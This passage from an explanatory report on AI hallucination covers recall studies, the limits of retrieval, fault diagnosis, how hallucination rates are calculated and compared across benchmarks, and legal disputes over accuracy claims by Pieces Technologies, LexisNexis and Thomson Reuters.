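Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied a similar question in much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested separately whether a model contained each fact and whether it could recall it. For the first test, they gave the model the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next. For example, an article on Oasis would stop just before the name of the club where the band first played. To test recall, they asked questions without the passage, in two wordings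 and in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro contained 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When the models could write out their reasoning first, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models of this kind contained but had not recalled directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they did not appear to contain. Simhi and colleagues found a similar difference when steering small models, so the distinction between missing and unrecalled facts probably isn't limited to weak models. In large models, though, missing facts made up a much smaller share of the errors.

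Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. This is consistent with the rewording test, because a wording can help on some questions and hurt on others while the average stays the same. But it suggests that a team is unlikely to find one phrasing style that works better everywhere. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it contained when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when it reversed that order.

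All of this concerns facts prominent enough for Wikipedia. Reasoning won't recover a shop's current refund limit if the model was never given it, so retrieval remains the obvious remedy for facts like that.

### What retrieval leaves unrepaired

Companies often sell retrieval as the cure for hallucination, notably to lawyers. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a better search could achieve for a system that already has one. It sorts 100 errors by an assistant that answers questions about software documentation:

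- In 53, the answer got an exact detail wrong, such as a default port number.
- In 24, the answer was incomplete.
- In 19, the relevant passage never reached the model.
- In 4, the answer added something that the documentation did not support.

Even a perfect search would therefore have addressed only 19 of the 100 errors. For many of the 53, copying the number or command straight from the page might make more sense than letting the model write it out again.

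More retrieval can even do harm. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers do not steadily improve as the search finds more of the relevant material, possibly because the model then has to pick the right passage out of more text. It also identifies what it calls a packing failure, in which the search finds the right passage but the software leaves the crucial part out of what it gives the model. Someone who looked only at the search results would think the model had ignored the evidence.

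Retrieval helps least when errors come from faulty reasoning. On one set of instruction-following tasks, *HalluGuard* (2026) attributes 89% of 3,499 errors to faulty logic and 11% to wrong facts. On a set of mathematics problems, faulty logic accounted for about 98% of errors. A company would learn very little about retrieval's value for either kind of work from its average benefit on factual questions.

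### Finding the fault in a running system

A deployer can often use its own records to tell some of these failures apart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule based on two scores. One measures how much of the necessary evidence reached the model, and the other how faithful the answer is to the material the model received. If the evidence score is low, the fault lies in retrieval, even if the answer is faithful. If the evidence score is good but the answer is unfaithful, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. If both scores are good, a person should check whether the supposedly correct answer is itself wrong.

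In a simulation, testers planted the causes of 600 wrong answers, and the rule identified the cause 91% of the time. Real cases would be harder because another AI model has to estimate both scores, and it makes mistakes. The categories are also broad. The shop's outdated page would count as a retrieval fault, but a new search engine would not help until someone deleted the page.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a working personal AI assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. Four were fabrications. In one of them, a bug saved a web error page where the assistant expected news, and the model turned it into an industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

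Wu traces all four fabrications to bad material that the surrounding software had put in the model's input, and concludes that the fix belongs in that software. The main repairs were to keep error messages out of the input and to label the source of each piece of material. This is a good example of how an engineer told that "the model hallucinated" would look for the fix in the wrong place. It is not quite conclusive, since a more careful model might have recognised an error page and stopped. Wu also owns the system and sorted the incidents with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also drafted the paper. There was no independent check on the sorting.

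Diagnosis becomes much harder when an agent works in several steps. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted a fault at one step of a three-step search, let the agent continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could find the faulty step afterwards. One method located 91% of the faults at the first step and none at the later two. It blamed the first step in 96% of all failures, so the 91% is little evidence that it can diagnose faults. Two better methods found only 25% to 48% of the later faults. These figures come from only 100 failed runs, but they suggest that deployers need to check each step as it happens if they want to know what went wrong.

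Where diagnosis is possible, repairs aimed at particular errors can work well. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that translate business problems, such as planning production, into equations and code. In one case, an inequality was reversed in both the equations and the code. They wrote repair rules for 24 kinds of error, each specifying the evidence a repair needs and the changes it may make. With these rules, accuracy on their main test rose from 44.8% to 64.9%. The repairs spoiled only 0.6% of the answers that had been right, but fixed only 37% of the wrong ones.

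Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) reported more modest results in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*. They added rules to the prompt against two kinds of error in software design diagrams, misread requirements and unsound reasoning. This raised the average score by four percentage points. A later check for a third kind, in which the diagram departs from the model's own reasoning, brought no consistent further gain. The experiment had only 13 cases. The most common kind of error also differed between two DeepSeek models, so a team may have to repeat its diagnosis whenever it changes models.

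### The case for keeping one definition

Liu and colleagues accept that different tasks need different engineering but argue that a shared definition helps predict which remedy will work. In their scheme, retrieval lets the model see more of what the tester has specified as true, so it should help when that truth consists of separate facts in documents, but do little when it is the current state of a program or web page. Retrieval also cannot supply an answer that the model has to infer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

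This is a good answer to the complaint that one definition can't guide repairs, but it works only because the tester has already described the situation in detail. Someone who reports only that a chatbot "hallucinates" hasn't provided those details.

The scheme also has trouble with the causes of errors. Its formula counts any false claim in the output as a hallucination, but in their discussion Liu and colleagues exclude errors that occur because training rewarded confident answers even where the model registers its own uncertainty. The output alone doesn't show whether that exclusion applies. DeepSeek's three wrong birthdays are hallucinations under the formula, but perhaps not under the discussion, if Kalai and colleagues are right that scoring rules encourage such guesses.

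Most of the same researchers then built a benchmark based on the definition, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). It tests models on simple grid-based games, chess and command-line work, where software can determine the right answer exactly. They write that misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation need "different forms of mitigation". In the grid games, the model Kimi K2.6 had an error rate of 9.3% overall but 47% on questions about cause and effect. Kim and colleagues agree with the unifiers that testers should report the types separately, but the two groups disagree about which outputs should be called hallucinations.

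A stronger defence of the single label is that some remedies help with several failures at once, so a team can use them without diagnosing each one. Extra reasoning sometimes has this effect. On the command-line questions in *HalluWorld*, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 86%, with gains in every category. In the grid games, it cut the same model's errors on directly visible facts from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its errors on cause and effect from 19.7% to 24%.

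Rewarding abstention, as Kalai and colleagues propose, is probably the best candidate for a general remedy, because a model can decline to answer whatever the reason for its uncertainty. Even GPT-5.5 and o3, the best performers on the command-line questions in *HalluWorld*, gave a definite answer to 23% of the questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine". But abstaining does not complete a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a web agent that misses a "Submit" button. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to continue, it avoids a false statement, but the form remains unsent.

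Abstention also depends on the model showing some uncertainty, but models make many errors without showing any. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, inviting the model to say "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations from 36% to 4% but left semantic illusions almost unchanged, at 62% and 64%. Simhi and colleagues found that some methods that performed well on average did especially badly on errors made with high certainty, even though the model contained the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports the same weakness in methods that rely on measures of certainty. A developer can make such a method stricter to catch more of these errors, but it will then also reject more correct answers given with low certainty.

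## How a hallucination rate is calculated

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by a total, and the tester has to choose what to count in each. The number of errors depends on which definition of "hallucination" the tester uses. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers, 30 of which begin "I'm not sure, but maybe". A tester who counts every wrong answer records 100 hallucinations, while one who uses Kim and colleagues' definition records 70, because it excludes errors that come with a warning. The choice of total can change the rate even more.

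### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose two systems face the same 1,000 factual questions, with these results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 800 |
| Abstained | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong | 100 | 180 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 10% | 18% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 12.5% | 18.4% |
| Wrong, out of questions it did not get right | 33.3% | 90% |

Each of the three rates is a sensible measure of something different. The first is the chance that a question of this kind gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false, given that the system offered one. The third is how often the system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A reader who saw only the 90% might conclude that System B is wrong nine times in ten, when it is right eight times in ten.

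The third rate can also rise when a system gets better. If System A correctly answered 100 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 800 correct answers, 100 abstentions and the same 100 errors. Its rate would rise from 33.3% to 50%.

System B is more accurate than System A but has a higher hallucination rate however the rate is calculated, so a buyer can't choose between them on either figure alone. B gives 100 more right answers and 80 more wrong ones. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, B is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might hold for a pub quiz but surely not for drug doses. If a test deducts one point per error, B leads by 620 points to 600, but if it deducts three, A leads by 400 to 260. With no penalty, B leads by 100 points, and Kalai and colleagues object to such scoring because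 it encourages guessing.

### Claims, answers and documents

The tester must also decide whether to count false statements or the answers and documents that contain them. If each statement in a summary has a 0.1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a summary with 50 statements has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ chance of containing at least one error, or about 4.9%. A seller could therefore truthfully describe the system as 99.9% accurate even though about one summary in 20 contains a mistake.

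Real errors may not be independent, since misreading one sentence can make several statements wrong. If errors always came in groups of five within a summary, and the average stayed at 0.1% of statements, only 1% of the summaries would contain any. Converting a rate per statement into a rate per document therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

OpenAI has published error rates both per claim and per response. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, the company's system card (the safety and testing document that accompanies a model) reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. If each response made seven or eight independent claims, a 0.8% error rate per claim would put at least one error in about 5.8% of responses. The comparison is inexact because the published 5.8%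 counts only major errors.

A hallucination rate per claim can easily be mistaken for a rate per response. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time and infers that roughly one response in ten could contain a hallucination. But OpenAI reported responses with major errors separately, which suggests that the 9.6% is a share of claims. If so, a response with ten independent claims would contain at least one error almost two-thirds of the time.

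Counting only "major" errors lowers the hallucination rate, and how much depends on who decides which errors are major. For example, the health software company Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate". A grader might consider a wrong return deadline in a chatbot's reply minor, but a customer who relies on it and sends headphones back a week late loses the whole refund.

### Choosing the questions and the judge

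Testers usually choose hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The error rates are therefore higher than most users would see. OpenAI built the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to tests of factual recall. For example, ECLeKTic, a multilingual test from Google, uses facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them.

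Few testers can afford to pay people to check thousands of answers, so they often use an AI model instead. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from the retrieval company Vectara, reports that both purpose-built detectors and general models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

A judge's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination, and the judge catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound summaries. It will flag 16 summaries correctly and 49 wrongly. The reported rate is then 6.5%, more than three times the true 2%, and about three-quarters of the flagged summaries are sound. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of sound summaries, the reported rate would be about 2.6%. OpenAI used an AI judge that could search the web to obtain GPT-5.2's rate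 of 0.8% of claims. At a rate that low, a small change in the judge's false alarms could matter as much as a change in the model.

Testers sometimes change the grading model while a benchmark is in use. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, switched the grader for its hallucination benchmark from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had picked for its strong agreement with human judgement. The company reports that most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, but the index averages many tests, so scores on the hallucination benchmark could have changed more.

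### How the same model ranks on different benchmarks

Three benchmarks in current use measure quite different things:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the main figure counts | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts | Right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones and none for abstaining | Academic and industry sources, from which an AI agent wrote the questions |
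| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarise a supplied article | Summaries with material the article does not support | More than 7,700 unpublished articles |
| Humanity's First Exam | Answer easy questions about text and images | Correct answers, on one try or consistently | New questions that at least one recent model had got wrong |

Vectara tests models for hallucination in the oldest of the four senses, unfaithfulness to a source. Its articles run from 50 to 24,000 words. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* explains that Vectara separately reports how often a model answered at all, and warns against applying the results to anything except summaries. A model could score very well with almost no factual knowledge of its own, because the article supplies all the facts it needs.

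Vectara runs a second leaderboard with a different judge, FaithJudge, which is given annotated examples before it grades. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o's rate, 15.85%, is slightly lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 16.05%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported a rate of 12.9% for GPT-4o. FaithJudge's figure measures faithfulness to supplied text and OpenAI's measures the accuracy of claims, so the similar GPT-4o rates do not confirm each other.

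The AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its main figure is a net score from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a separate hallucination rate, which is calculated over the questions that a model did not get right, the third total from the worked example. In November 2025 the best model had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

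By 1 November 2026 the best net score was 54, on a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has a different leader for each of its three measures:

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 (first) | About 59%* | 11% (second) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 (third) | 68% (first) | About 70%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Outside the top three | Under 50%* | 4% (first) |

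\* Worked out from the published figures, on the assumption that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate of the models tested, yet its hallucination rate is about 70%. It got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so it gave a false answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on only about 5% of all questions. Whether that makes Carbon the better model depends on how much harm an error does, as it did for Systems A and B. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it would often leave users without an answer they needed.

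MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. This means only that when the model lacked the right answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partial one, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%.

The choice of questions also affects rankings. On that earlier board, GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44, just ahead of Fable 5.1 with 43. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and warned that this would lower most scores, but Fable 5.1's score rose to 46, and no GPT-6 model was in the top three. Artificial Analysis does seem to have avoided a common problem, in which models do better on public questions than on private ones because developers have trained them on the public ones. Across 86 models,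 scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Right once and right every time

Most of these rates come from asking each question once, while a business may ask a model nearly the same question thousands of times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference this makes. They wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

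On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop was much larger for weaker models, one of which succeeded at least once on nearly all the groups but was consistent on only 18.6%.

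The exam counts any wrong answer, not just hallucinations, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selects for questions that models get wrong some of the time, so it probably widens the gap between single-try and consistent accuracy. The size of the gap on ordinary questions is unknown, but a low single-try error rate does not make a model dependable for repeated work.

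Accuracy on a single try is also easy to confuse with accuracy over a set of tries, where one error fails the whole set. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came top with 92.4% and that even the best model therefore "fails nearly 8% of the time". That figure is the failure rate for whole sets. On any single try, the model was wrong only 2% to 4% of the time.

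### What developers publish

Developers don't report factual errors in a common format. OpenAI gives error rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 as shares of claims and of responses. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the share of correct answers on two recall tests: 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified (Google's version of OpenAI's SimpleQA) and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. But for ECLeKTic it gives the share of wrong answers, 12.1%.

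A model's accuracy doesn't determine its hallucination rate. Mythos Preview didn't correctly answer 29.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions. If it abstained on all of those questions, its hallucination rate would be zero, and if it answered all of them wrongly, the rate would be 100%. The headline scores for Google's Humanity's First Exam also count correct answers without distinguishing false answers from refusals.

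Launch announcements often give a percentage reduction, which is harder still to interpret. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, AINews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, on a set of real ChatGPT queries with identifying details removed. Particle News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2, Touting Fewer Hallucinations in 'Thinking' Variant* puts the reduction in factual errors at 38%. The system card figures that Aigazine reports allow at least four more answers:

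| Compared with | Unit | Earlier model | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Responses with a major error | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 0.8% | 27% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 5.8% | 21% |

All of these could be honest descriptions of the same model. The reductions look larger against GPT-5.1 because GPT-5.1 did worse than the model before it. Comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor is normal practice, but here part of the improvement only reversed GPT-5.1's decline.

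A percentage reduction also does not show the starting rate or any change in the number of right answers. A fall from 10% to 6% and a fall from 1% to 0.6% are both 40% reductions, though the first prevents ten times as many errors. A company that replaced System B with System A could advertise 44% fewer wrong answers without mentioning that right answers had fallen by an eighth.

Customers also can't add up the reductions from one launch to the next. GPT-5's rate of incorrect claims was 9.6%, which was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while the later card lists a rate of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The two figures are for different variants of GPT-5, and OpenAI published them months apart. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its graders, data and test methods change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards directly with the new ones. It also notes that its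 figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested.

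## Accuracy claims in marketing and the authorities that police them

A company that advertises a hallucination rate is making a factual claim, and in the United States it needs a reasonable basis for that claim before publishing it. Whether the claim is deceptive depends on how customers would reasonably understand it, so a private definition protects the seller only if customers know about it. If hospitals take "severe hallucination" to mean any mistake that could hurt a patient, the seller needs evidence about mistakes of that kind, even if its own staff use the term for something rarer.

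### The Pieces settlement

Pieces, a company in Dallas, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. A press release from Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients in seven months. It gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. Both mean less than one in 1,000, but only the second is limited to severe errors. Pieces guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive expected to reach less than one severe error per million summaries.

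The advertising that the Texas Attorney General later investigated gave lower figures. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, quotes them as "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000". These figures again agree, but they are a hundredth of the 2023 rate. The software may have improved that much, but only a percent sign separates ".001" from ".001%", and a hospital manager comparing the two could easily miss it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* applies the first figure to "critical" hallucinations and the second to "severe" ones. If that is right, Pieces advertised the same limit for two grades of error, and a buyer would have needed to know how the two grades differed.

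At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The state alleged that the advertised rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived those hospitals, in breach of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The two sides negotiated an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state in place of a lawsuit. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that they asked a district court to approve it in late August 2024. The state announced the agreement on 18 September, and no court decided whether the rates were false.

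The agreement, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, defines hallucination as a generative AI product "creating an output that is incorrect or misleading". This is the broadest of the four meanings in use. It covers trivial errors as well as dangerous ones, and would include a summary that faithfully copied a wrong dose from the patient's chart. Pieces had advertised a rate for a much smaller class of errors, so the rate could have been correct by the company's own measure and still have misled a hospital that understood the word as the state did.

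The main duty in the agreement addresses that gap. Whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, it must either disclose what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The audit option is weaker in one respect, because an auditor could confirm the figure without the customer learning what "severe" meant.

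Pieces also agreed not to mislead customers about accuracy, testing, monitoring or training data, and not to conceal payments to people who endorse its products. It must give customers documentation that covers:

- the data and models used in training
- the intended purpose of each product
- known risks, including physical or financial injury from inaccurate output
- kinds of misuse that make errors more likely
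- whatever users need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy"

The agreement lasts five years and includes no payment. Pieces denied wrongdoing and objected to the state's description of the deal. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) lists the company's objections: the agreement does not mention the safety of Pieces' products, no evidence shows a risk to the public, and the agreement concerned only how the company reported hallucination rates on its own severity scale. Pieces also pointed out that the state can cancel the agreement after one year, on request. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "strongly" believed its stated rate was accurate.

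Pieces was right that it had paid no penalty and that nobody had proved a violation. Its point about safety is less convincing because, although the state alleged only potential harm to patients, the agreement requires Pieces to disclose the risk of physical injury. Pieces also argued that it had spent years building its own scale for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry had no common one. Using its own scale was therefore reasonable, but the lack of a common one is an even stronger reason to publish that scale beside the number.

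Abridge, another clinical AI company, publishes the test it uses for a "major" error. An unsupported claim is major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or would have a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A hospital might define major errors differently, but it could apply this test to a sample of its own notes and check whether it gets a similar rate of them.

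### The evidence behind a rate of 1 in 100,000

Very low rates take an enormous amount of checking to support. Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries, chosen at random, and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the reviewers need enough summaries to bring that chance down to 5%:

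(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The table applies this to the two rates Pieces advertised and the one its chief executive predicted. The last column assumes a review takes five minutes.

| Claimed rate | Summaries to review, with no severe error found | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 250,000 hours |

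One person working 2,000 hours a year would need twelve and a half years to review the 300,000 summaries in the middle row. A single severe error in the sample would raise the required number to about 474,000. If reviewers noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would need about 375,000 summaries even after finding none.

Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, so it had plenty to sample. Getting somebody to compare hundreds of thousands of them with the patients' records is harder. Doctors' routine corrections are a poor substitute. In the 2023 press release, an executive at one client hospital praised the low percentage of edits that clinicians made, but that percentage doesn't include errors that busy doctors missed.

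Even if the true rate were just under 1 in 100,000, up to 54 of those 5.4 million summaries could contain a severe error. If the rate were per statement rather than per summary, and each summary had 50 statements, there could be about 2,700 severe errors.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Sellers of legal research tools made stronger promises than Pieces did. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext promised that its assistant "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which had bought Casetext, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its Westlaw research tool.

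In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale tested these claims by putting 202 questions to three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own practice guides. They gave the same questions to GPT-4, without retrieval, for comparison. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams; 70 depended on a particular court or date; 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion; and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they could not keep only those that the products failed.

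The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, and so did correct answers without citations. A fourth grader, working only from the written instructions, rechecked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Magesh and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, with these results:

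| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

\* Worked out from the other columns.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved it largely by giving incomplete answers. Westlaw hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, but its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each one had more room for a mistake. Dividing by length, which is only a rough adjustment, reduces the ratio to about 1.2 to 1.

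A product could fail this test and still match its advertising, as one exchange shows. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The link led to a real document, so the citation was free of hallucinations in the narrowest sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations. They cite a report that Lexis+ AI sometimes failed even this standard by citing cases from a future year.

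The sellers didn't agree on what "hallucination" meant either, so a lawyer could not tell from their marketing which errors no longer needed checking. LexisNexis's promise was about linked citations. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another, quoted in a company press release, defined it as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

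Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because a search for the case finds nothing. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a real US Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held, an error a lawyer could discover only by reading the opinion. In another, it reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

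The causes of hallucination also differed between products. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor searching to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and poor searching to 47%. An answer could have more than one cause, and the researchers had to infer the causes without seeing inside the systems. Both companies promoted retrieval as their protection against hallucination, but a better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

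### How the sellers replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In a statement reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark, which the first version had used against Ask Practical Law AI, was about Westlaw's tool.

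Both objections were fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the product it had called the right one to test, and that product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, which used questions typical of what customers asked, showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, with a third to settle disagreements. The company argued that the Stanford questions included types its users rarely or never submit. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. They wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the sellers claimed.

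Hard questions are a fair test of some claims but not others. A single counterexample refutes a promise of 100%, however unusual the question. Checking a claim of 90% accuracy in normal use requires a representative sample of customers' questions, which only the seller has. The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless the executive didn't count most of the inaccurate answers as hallucinations.

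LexisNexis publicized the study in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*, presenting it as proof that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. That was true, but Ask Practical Law AI drew on a much smaller library, and Lexis+ AI had still hallucinated on about one question in six. When LexisNexis launched a new version of its tool that spring, it described its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This is more careful than the original slogan because it limits the promise to linked citations.

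Thomson Reuters moved away from the word "hallucination" altogether. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, published in August 2024, Westlaw's head of product management recommended "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because people often define "hallucination" narrowly as fabrication (Dahn, 2024). He reasoned that customers worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for their question. He also disclosed that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions. At 90% accuracy, roughly 150,000 of the answers would have contained an inaccuracy.

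Dahn considered most of these errors fairly harmless because lawyers are supposed to read the cases an answer cites. Magesh and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a wrong answer with a real citation is more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. Dahn is right about lawyers who read every source, but that reading takes up some of the time the product is meant to save. He acknowledged this, writing that lawyers would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

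These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, which ran on models that developers have since replaced several times. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers, and all four systems scored higher than the lawyers overall. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test provides no updated rate for the products in the Stanford study.

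### Federal cases and Italian warnings

The Federal Trade Commission has acted against several AI companies over claims about what their products could do, usually without relying on the word "hallucination". In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In February 2025 the Commission finalized an order that bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs as well as a professional.

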